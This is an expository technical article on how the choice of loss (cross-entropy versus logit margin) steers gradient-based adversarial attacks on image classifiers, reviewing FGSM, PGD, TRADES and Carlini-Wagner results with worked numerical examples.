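# Using the logits of all classes, not only the true label, in adversarial attack gradients

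## Logits, cross-entropy and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning system make a mistake. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can give an altered picture a different label even when it looks identical to the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described such inputs for deep neural networks. Attackers now mostly find them with gradients. They compute how a small change to each pixel would change a number derived from the classifier's outputs, then shift all the pixels to increase that number.

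The attacker has to choose the number whose gradient the attack follows. It is usually a function of the correct class's probability, but it could also use the scores of every class. The question is which of these outputs should guide the attack and how much the choice matters.

### From logits to a loss

A classifier with K classes takes an input x and returns K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, one per class. These scores are the logits. The predicted class is simply the one with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, practitioners apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

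p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class.

Training also needs a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. The standard one is cross-entropy on the true label y, L = −log p_y (natural logarithm). It is zero when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

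Take a picture of a cat and a classifier with three classes, before and after a small alteration to the picture:

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true) | 2.0 | 0.665 | 1.2 | 0.363 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.490 |
| Truck | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.3 | 0.147 |

Before the alteration, the model predicts "cat" and the cross-entropy is −log 0.665, or 0.41. Afterwards, the dog logit is the highest, so the model predicts "dog", and the cross-entropy rises to 1.01.

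### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Without a limit on the alteration, the task is trivial, since the attacker could paste in a photograph of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that the classifier mislabels and that lies within a distance ε, the perturbation budget, of a natural input x. Under the L-infinity norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels and leave the rest alone.

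In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.031. A perturbation that changes every number by this full amount has an L2 length of about 1.74.

Such budgets are a convention. Carlini and colleagues concede that they match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

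The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture, all its parameters and how any defence works, so it can compute every logit for any input and the gradient of any differentiable function of the logits. A black-box attacker has less information, perhaps only the predicted label. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, because a classifier that resists them also resists the weaker black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

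### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Training a network means holding the inputs fixed and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. FGSM holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network to get the logits (the forward pass), computes the loss, and runs the calculation backwards to get one derivative per pixel. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction.

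For a linear function, keeping only the sign of the gradient increases the output as much as an L-infinity budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, the signed step raises the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Suppose the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit and the weights have average magnitude 0.01. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a budget of 0.031 raises the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95, nearly enough to close the gap of 1 between cat and dog in the example above.

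Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at x as if it stayed constant all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget. Where the loss surface curves, an attack works better if it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard method under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. With an L-infinity budget, PGD runs as follows.

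1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Run a forward pass to get the logits at the current point.
3. Compute the loss from the logits and the label.
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
5. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
6. Project: pull back any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.
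7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times.
8. If the classifier still gives the right label, start again from a new random point. Each such fresh run is a restart.

Projection keeps the total change to the image within the attacker's budget. For example, a pixel that started at 0.500 with a budget of 0.031 can rise to at most 0.531. If a step of 0.008 takes it from 0.527 to 0.535, the attacker sets it back to 0.531. The attacker also clips values to the range that a valid image allows, which is 0 to 255 for 8-bit pixels (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length before taking the step, and the projection scales down the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

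Extra steps and restarts do make attacks stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. FGSM cut its accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. On their MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Twenty restarts of the same attack reduced it to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps each to 89.3%.

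### Where the loss enters

In the list above, the loss appears only in step 3 and affects the attack through the gradient in step 4. By the chain rule, that gradient is a weighted sum over the K classes. The term for class j is the gradient of z_j with respect to the pixels, which points in the direction that raises z_j most steeply, multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with z_j. Changing the loss at a given image changes only these K multipliers, because the gradients of the logits depend on the classifier and not on the loss. An attacker can therefore replace cross-entropy with, for example, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the true one, and leave the starting points, step size, projection and number of restarts unchanged.

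Misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate loss, a differentiable function to maximise in its place. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, write PGD as a procedure that leaves the choice of surrogate open, and the surrogate may even change at each restart. Their version uses the surrogate only to choose directions and judges success by the predicted label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the definition of the loss the key component of any attack tailored to a particular defence.

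Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. This does not establish that the choice of loss hardly matters, because the loss they measured was cross-entropy, and an input that raises cross-entropy slightly less might still be the one that changes the label.

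### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning they accept any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms of FGSM. The targeted form computes the loss on t instead of the true label y, and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it. A targeted attack is therefore already guided by the probability of a class other than the true one.

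Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a classifier that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones. People who propose attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, and people who propose defences tend to report untargeted ones. The choice also depends on the number of classes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many similar categories, because an untargeted attack might only change a German shepherd into a Doberman, which may not mean much.

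### Success rate and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 870 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack changes the label on 400 of those 870. The attack success rate is 400/870, or 46%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, here 470 in 1,000, or 47%. Papers that propose attacks tend to report success rate and papers about defences tend to report robust accuracy, so it is worth checking the denominator. When an evaluation uses several restarts or attacks, an image should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask for results for each image as well as averages for each attack.

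### Adversarial training and TRADES

The most durable defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut their MNIST network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD, and trained on PGD-perturbed inputs instead. At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, and the update then lowers the loss on the perturbed input.

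Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss adds two terms, the cross-entropy on the clean image and a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on a perturbed one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives that difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The attack inside TRADES maximises this difference, so it doesn't use the true label. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a heavy weight on the penalty had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD. Zhang and colleagues report 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

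### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A failed attack does not prove that there is no adversarial example within the budget, because the attack may have been too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy can be overestimated even when it barely changes with more PGD steps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 on their TRADES network, robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Gowal and colleagues then reduced the published CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to 53.07% at the same perturbation budget, using an attack with a different loss for each wrong class. That attack needs several restarts by design, so the loss may not account for the whole drop.

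*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for weak attacks. The test keeps all but the last layer of a defended network and fits a new two-class output layer around a test image, so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the perturbation budget. An attack that cannot find it is too weak to support claims about the original network's robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test.

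A frequent cause of such failures is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) mentions the case of a network whose softmax saturates, where rounding can leave the loss and its gradient at exactly zero. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, found masking in seven, and defeated six of those completely and one partially. Sometimes the attacker only needs to change the loss function, because a gradient that vanishes after the softmax may still be intact in the logits.

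## What cross-entropy on the true label sees and what it misses

Cross-entropy on the true label, −log p_y, depends only on p_y, the probability of the true class. Two outputs with the same p_y have the same loss, however the classifier spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes. For example, one alteration of the cat picture might lead the three-class classifier to give probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.58 for dog and 0.02 for truck, while another leads it to give 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The loss is 0.92 both times, but the classifier predicts "dog" after the first alteration and "cat" after the second.

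An attack on cross-entropy still takes the wrong classes into account. Every logit appears in the denominator of the softmax, so p_y changes when any of them changes, and the gradient measures how fast. The two altered outputs have different gradients even though their loss is the same. After the first alteration, a small rise in the dog logit lowers p_y 29 times as much as the same rise in the truck logit. After the second, the two rises have equal effect.

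Papers sometimes confuse the loss's value with its gradient. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Sequential Difference Maximization* that the inventors of FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues, set out to minimise the true class's logit. Goodfellow and colleagues actually maximise the training cost, which for a softmax classifier is normally the cross-entropy. These objectives differ because a perturbation that lowers every logit by 1 lowers the true logit but leaves the probabilities, the cross-entropy and the predicted class unchanged.

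### The gradient, logit by logit

Writing out the softmax turns the loss into

L = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. For the true class, the term −z_y contributes a further −1. So the derivatives are:

- ∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every wrong class j
- ∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1 for the true class

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes this pattern as "prediction - target", meaning the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the unaltered cat picture, the derivatives are −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck. They add up to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

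The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it, this is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j

One more step makes the formula easier to interpret. The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the true-class term splits into one piece of size p_j for each wrong class. Pairing each piece with the matching ∇z_j gives

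∇L = (1 − p_y) · Σ_{j≠y} w_j ∇(z_j − z_y), where w_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

Each ∇(z_j − z_y) is the direction that most steeply raises the logit of wrong class j relative to that of the true class. The attack combines these directions using the class weights w_j, which are positive and sum to one. For the cat picture, the weights are 73% for dog and 27% for truck. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) derives a weighted sum of the same kind for targeted attacks.

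The factor 1 − p_y changes only the gradient's length, and FGSM and PGD discard that length. At a given image, the loss therefore affects the step's direction only through the class weights, unless 1 − p_y is so small that the gradient rounds to zero.

The gradient's length does matter for methods that use the raw gradient. In a targeted attack, the factor that scales the gradient is one minus the target's probability. Ozbulak and colleagues find that the gradient is strong at the start, when the classifier is confident in some other class, and vanishes once the target's probability is close to 1. In an untargeted attack, the gradient is instead weakest at the start, especially on the images the classifier is most confident about.

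### Margin and soft margin

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_y) gives another form of the loss, which Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, use in their proofs:

L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

The sum now runs over the wrong classes only. Its logarithm is the soft margin:

s = log(Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)) − z_y, so that L = log(1 + exp(s))

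Cross-entropy rises exactly when the soft margin rises, so maximising one maximises the other. But whether the classifier makes a mistake is determined by the sign of the ordinary margin, m = z_r − z_y, rather than the sign of the soft margin. Here r is the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit.

The class weights connect the two. The runner-up's share of the sum of exponentials over the wrong classes is w_r, so that sum equals exp(z_r)/w_r. Taking logarithms gives

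s = m + log(1/w_r)

If a single wrong class holds nearly all of the wrong-class probability, w_r is close to 1 and the soft margin is almost equal to the margin. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, w_r is 1/(K − 1) and the soft margin exceeds the margin by log(K − 1). This is the maximum excess, because w_r is the largest of K − 1 shares and so cannot be smaller than 1/(K − 1). It is 2.20 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand.

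An attack can therefore raise cross-entropy by raising the margin. It can also do so by spreading probability more evenly across the wrong classes while the margin stays the same, but this brings the input no closer to being misclassified.

With two classes, the only wrong class has weight 1, so the soft margin equals the margin m and the loss is log(1 + exp(m)). Maximising cross-entropy is therefore exactly the right objective. Goodfellow and colleagues study this case with logistic regression, where FGSM is exact because the model is linear. On a model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. They point out that with more classes, one perturbation usually cannot align with all the classes' weight vectors at once.

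### Two attacks on one image

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem by altering a CIFAR-10 test image in two ways, both within the usual budget of 8/255. One attack failed and the other succeeded. They printed all ten logits for each version, and the last four rows of this table are calculated from those logits.

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | 1.438 | 2.864 |
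| Runner-up logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| True-class probability | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Runner-up probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Runner-up's class weight | 29% | 88% |
| Soft margin | 0.835 | 0.631 |
| Cross-entropy with all logits doubled | 0.62 | 1.32 |

The failed attack has the higher loss even though its margin is lower by 0.905. In the failed attack, the classifier spreads the wrong-class probability over many classes, which adds 1.237 to the soft margin. The successful attack has most of its probability on one wrong class, which adds only 0.128. An attacker who minimised only the true class's logit would also prefer the failed attack, because that logit is lower there.

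Cross-entropy leaves out p_r, the runner-up's probability, here. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that adding log p_r to the cross-entropy gives the margin, because the softmax denominators cancel. The margin is 1.196 + log 0.2024 = −0.40 for the failed attack and 1.057 + log 0.5745 = 0.50 for the successful one.

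The last row of the table shows that the order of the losses depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit changes neither prediction, but the successful attack now has more than twice the loss of the failed one. The margins double, while the runner-up's class weight rises from 29% to 53% in the failed attack and from 88% to almost 100% in the successful one. The soft margin therefore exceeds the margin by less in both attacks, so the margins mostly determine which loss is larger.

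Liu and colleagues conclude from the pair that minimising the true class's probability is an unreasonable objective, and they base an attack on the gap between the highest wrong-class probability and the true class's. The pair shows that cross-entropy can rank two perturbations of a real image in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how often this happens, or that an attack following the cross-entropy gradient would have reached the worse one.

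### The ambiguous band

Some loss values do show whether the prediction is correct. If the loss is below log 2 (about 0.693), then p_y is above one half, so no other class can match it and the prediction is correct. If the loss is above log K, then p_y is below 1/K. Since K probabilities that sum to one cannot all be below 1/K, some wrong class must have a higher probability than the true class, and the prediction is wrong. If the loss is between log 2 and log K, the prediction can be right or wrong.

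Le and colleagues prove that neither limit can be tightened. If all wrong classes tie just below the true class, the output is correct, but its loss can be arbitrarily close to log K. If one wrong class ties with the true class, which they count as an error, and the rest have negligible probability, the loss is close to log 2.

With two classes, both limits are log 2, so the band has no width. It widens as classes are added, running from 0.693 to 1.099 with three classes, to 2.303 with ten and to 6.908 with a thousand. Both of Liu and colleagues' outputs lie inside the ten-class band. The altered cat picture from the first section has a loss of 1.01, which lies inside the three-class band. An output that gives the true class 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each would have a higher loss, 1.08, and still be correct.

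How much this affects an attack depends on how the attack uses the loss. Plain PGD uses only the gradient, and the attacker can check the predicted label separately. Other methods, such as Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, also use the loss value. Auto-PGD halves its step size when the loss stops rising often enough, then returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With cross-entropy, that point may be correctly classified even if the attack has already passed through a misclassified one, so it is worth checking the label at every step and keeping any misclassified point.

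In practice, a higher cross-entropy usually comes with more mistakes. Croce and Hein attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, with 1,000 test images for each. Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. These averages can hide individual images on which the two measures disagree, but they suggest that cross-entropy is a usable guide on these networks.

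### Maximising an upper bound

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even an attacker who could maximise the cross-entropy loss perfectly might miss an adversarial example. This objection to cross-entropy as an attack objective is more general because it does not depend on PGD getting stuck or taking bad steps.

1. The attacker wants to maximise the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, but has to use a surrogate loss.
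2. The usual choice is the surrogate that people use in training. Surrogates for training are upper bounds on the error: their value is never below it.
3. An upper bound suits training, which minimises. Pushing the bound down limits how large the error can be.
4. The attacker maximises, and raising an upper bound does not force up the quantity underneath it.
5. So a perturbation that maximises the surrogate may leave the prediction correct, even when another perturbation within the budget would have changed it.

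With natural logarithms, cross-entropy isn't strictly an upper bound on the classification error, because a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1 but can have a loss as low as 0.693. Dividing the loss by log 2 fixes this without changing which perturbation maximises it.

The fourth step is correct, but it shows only that the attacker has no guarantee, not that maximising the loss ever fails. With two classes, the rescaled cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the error, but its maximiser is an adversarial example whenever one exists, so being an upper bound alone cannot explain a failure. The problem with three or more classes is that the loss can rise while the margin falls. An example is needed to show that this can mislead even an attacker who maximises the loss perfectly.

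In Example 1, Robey and colleagues compare two possible outputs for an image whose true class is the first. They call the output vectors logits, but the entries are probabilities, since they sum to one and the losses are their negative logarithms. In this example, ε is a small positive number, not the perturbation budget.

- Output A is (1/K + ε, 1/K − ε, 1/K, …, 1/K). The true class is narrowly ahead, so the prediction is correct.
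- Output B is (0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, 0, …, 0). The second class is narrowly ahead, so the prediction is wrong.

With ten classes and ε = 0.01, the loss is −log 0.11 ≈ 2.21 for A and −log 0.49 ≈ 0.71 for B. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy and can reach both outputs chooses A and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues say this attacker always chooses A, but that is true only when ε is below 1/4 − 1/(2K). This limit is 0.2 for ten classes and about 0.083 for three. For two classes it is zero, so the attacker correctly chooses B. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the example unchanged.

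Robey and colleagues also write that the surrogate's maximum can be "arbitrarily large" while the error stays at zero. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes can grow without limit, as it does in their example. For a fixed K, the loss of a correctly classified input cannot exceed log K, which is 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 with a thousand classes. Finding the exact maximum is therefore more informative than Robey and colleagues allow. If the largest loss within the budget is above log K, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example. If it is below log 2, no adversarial example exists within the budget, because any misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2. Only a maximum between log 2 and log K leaves open whether an adversarial example exists.

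### A classifier on which the perfect maximiser fails

Example 1 gives outputs but no classifier that produces them. An appendix to the same paper gives a linear classifier that does, with inputs x_1 and x_2 and three classes whose logits are −x_2, −x_1 and x_1. The input is (0, −1), which gives logits of 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly chooses class 1. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

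The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. Moving the same distance diagonally, by about (0.57, 0.57), gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier misclassifies the input as class 3. The loss is higher at the first point (0.97) than at the second (0.92), so even an attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly would miss this misclassification.

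Cross-entropy fails here because of how it weights the wrong classes. Classes 2 and 3 start with equal logits, so each gets half the weight. Moving left raises class 2's logit fastest, and moving right raises class 3's fastest. With equal weights, these two pushes cancel, leaving only the push that lowers the true logit. Moving 0.8 in that direction closes only 0.8 of the initial gap of 1. An attack on class 3 alone would move the same distance diagonally and gain about 1.13, which is enough to close the gap.

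More restarts wouldn't change where the attack ends up, because cross-entropy has no other local maximum within this budget. They could still help by luck, since about one in twenty random starting points is already misclassified, but an attacker would notice this only by checking labels along the way rather than just at the final point.

The failure also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged but moves the maximum of the cross-entropy to a perturbation of about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image, both of which cause misclassification. The example therefore proves that an exact maximiser of cross-entropy can fail, but the failure would not have appeared in an equivalent classifier with larger logits.

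The margin avoids this failure in principle. Robey and colleagues prove that if the attacker maximises z_j − z_y over all permitted perturbations and all wrong classes, the result is an adversarial example whenever one exists. Their attack follows from this and takes each wrong class in turn. A reviewer objected that nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a neural network. *A message to the AC*, a set of draft replies to the reviewers, responds that nobody can maximise cross-entropy exactly either, and that the proposition concerns the optimum, not what an algorithm will find. This is a fair defence of the proposition, but it also means that the theory doesn't show which loss gives better results when both searches stop short of the optimum, as they do on real networks.

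Smoothing the margin brings back part of the problem. In another appendix, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum over wrong classes with a log-sum-exp whose sharpness depends on a constant μ. The smoothed objective is also an upper bound on the original, not a lower bound as they state, because a log-sum-exp is never smaller than its largest term. It can exceed that term by up to log(K − 1)/μ, so the bound is close when μ is large. With μ = 1 and a single perturbation shared by all classes, the smoothed objective is the soft margin, and maximising it is the same as maximising cross-entropy.

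Le and colleagues extend the comparison from perturbations to whole classifiers. Their attacker has a budget for moving the test data as a whole, and the usual limit on each image is a special case. They prove that, at any positive budget, a classifier that is wrong on nearly everything under attack can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that is never wrong. For example, a classifier that always gives output B is wrong but has a lower loss than one that always gives output A, which is correct. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which, under attack, the network with the lower loss had the higher error rate. Average cross-entropy under attack therefore can't be used in place of robust accuracy.

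Their theorem also covers the margin loss, but the margin fails for a different reason than cross-entropy. For a single input, the margin has no ambiguous band, since it is negative for every correct prediction and zero or positive for every error. A few very large margins can outweigh many small ones, so the margin can mislead, but only when someone averages it over many inputs or compares its size across classifiers, and an attacker working on one image at a time does neither.

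### Class weights as a way to compare losses

The decomposition of the gradient into class weights is not special to cross-entropy. It works for any differentiable loss that stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, because the derivatives with respect to the logits then sum to zero. If the loss also rises with the wrong logits, the weights are positive or zero, and two such losses can differ in direction at a given image only through their weights. Three simple schemes serve as reference points:

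| Scheme | Loss that produces it | Runner-up's weight, failed attack of Liu and colleagues | Runner-up's weight, successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights | Cross-entropy | 29% | 88% |
| All weight on the runner-up | Margin | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weights | Mean wrong logit minus true logit | 11% | 11% |

In practice, minimising the true logit is close to giving all wrong classes equal weight. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) bases its geometric account of attack losses on the assumption that a network's logits sum to zero. The two sets of logits that Liu and colleagues print come close, with sums of 0.19 and about zero. If the sum is zero for every input, the mean wrong logit is −z_y/(K − 1), so raising it relative to the true logit is the same as lowering z_y. On such a network, an attack that minimised the true logit would treat all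 wrong classes alike, however far behind they were, whereas cross-entropy weights them by their probabilities.

Those weights also change during the attack. As one wrong class becomes more probable relative to the others, its weight grows and the next step favours it more, so the softmax scheme can start with a broad mixture and end up close to the runner-up scheme, as it has in the successful attack. The speed of this shift depends on the scale of the logits, because larger gaps between the wrong logits put more of the weight on the largest one.

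According to Xie and colleagues, the softmax weights let the attack explore several wrong classes at once but may make it harder to concentrate on the best one. They describe the attack as raising all the wrong logits in proportion to their probabilities. The multipliers in the gradient do follow those proportions, but the logits themselves don't necessarily rise that way. In Robey and colleagues' linear classifier, both wrong logits have positive multipliers, yet both are still at zero when the attack finishes.

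How much the weights matter depends on the classifier. The weighted sum always equals Σ_{j≠y} w_j ∇z_j − ∇z_y, so the true logit's gradient has a fixed coefficient of −1 and only the mixture of wrong-class gradients varies. If the pixel changes that raise the dog logit also raise the truck logit, all three schemes give nearly the same direction. The mixture also hardly matters if the true logit's gradient is much larger than any wrong logit's. The weights do matter for the linear classifier, because its wrong-class gradients point in exactly opposite directions and cancel under any scheme that weights them equally.

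## Losses that compare the true class with the runner-up

Instead of cross-entropy, an attacker can maximise the margin itself, m = z_r − z_y. As an attack objective, this is the margin loss. Its derivative is 1 for the runner-up's logit, −1 for the true logit and 0 for all the others. With respect to the pixels, the gradient is

∇m = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

Among the wrong classes, the margin loss puts all the weight on the runner-up. On the unaltered cat picture, the attack raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit and ignores the truck logit. The margin's gradient also lacks the factor 1 − p_y that appears in the cross-entropy gradient. If the true class has a probability of 0.999999, no derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is larger than a millionth, while the margin's derivatives with respect to the two logits it compares are still 1 and −1.

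The margin is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake, so Auto-PGD cannot discard a misclassified point in favour of a correctly classified one, though it can with cross-entropy. The attack compares all the logits to find the runner-up, but only the logits of the true class and the runner-up affect the gradient step.

The cross-entropy attack gets stuck on Robey and colleagues' linear classifier. With the margin attack, a random starting point breaks the tie between the two wrong logits, and the attack then moves diagonally to a misclassified point.

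### Carlini and Wagner's seven candidates

The margin loss goes back to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who designed targeted attacks. Instead of fixing a budget, they searched for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a target class t, by minimising

distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

Here f is a loss that should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier chooses t, and the constant c sets its weight against the distance. They compared seven candidates for f:

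| Loss to minimise | Mean L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy on the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2: highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4: one half minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5: a negative logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6: highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
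| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

These results are for 1,000 MNIST instances with random targets. For each instance, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with each. The mean distance covers successful attacks only, so the 3.22 for f2 comes from the 44% of cases where it worked. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10.

The logit margin, f6, performed best. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but it needed perturbations about 25% larger. Cross-entropy was the worst only among the losses that never failed, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer.

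They attribute the ranking to the constant c, which has to balance loss and distance throughout the search. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target's logit changes almost linearly, so the gradient of f6 stays roughly the same size. The target's probability changes very unevenly, and they report a gradient of about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large at the end, so the distance has little influence on the search.

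This explanation doesn't apply to PGD, because PGD has no c and discards the gradient's length. It also fits f4, which uses the probability itself, better than it fits cross-entropy. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the gradient of cross-entropy is strong at the start of a targeted attack.

The printed formula for f1 also has the wrong sign, and the one for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If Carlini and Wagner meant f5 to be minus the logarithm of twice the target's probability, then f5 differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, yet it did almost as well as the logit margin. The experiment is therefore good evidence against f2, f3 and f4 in this kind of search, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

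*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends losses computed from logits. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for two small CIFAR-10 networks when it used the logit margin as its loss. If the attack instead uses the cross-entropy or a loss computed from the softmax outputs, the loss can become zero, a problem related to gradient masking.

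### Stopping or continuing after success

In their final attack, Carlini and Wagner minimise

max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

The constant κ sets how far the attack goes after the classifier has chosen the target. With κ = 0, the loss is zero from that moment, so the search only shrinks the perturbation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* notes. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds the next highest by 5, which makes the target about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for their main attacks and propose larger values to find adversarial examples that also fool other networks, including one protected by defensive distillation.

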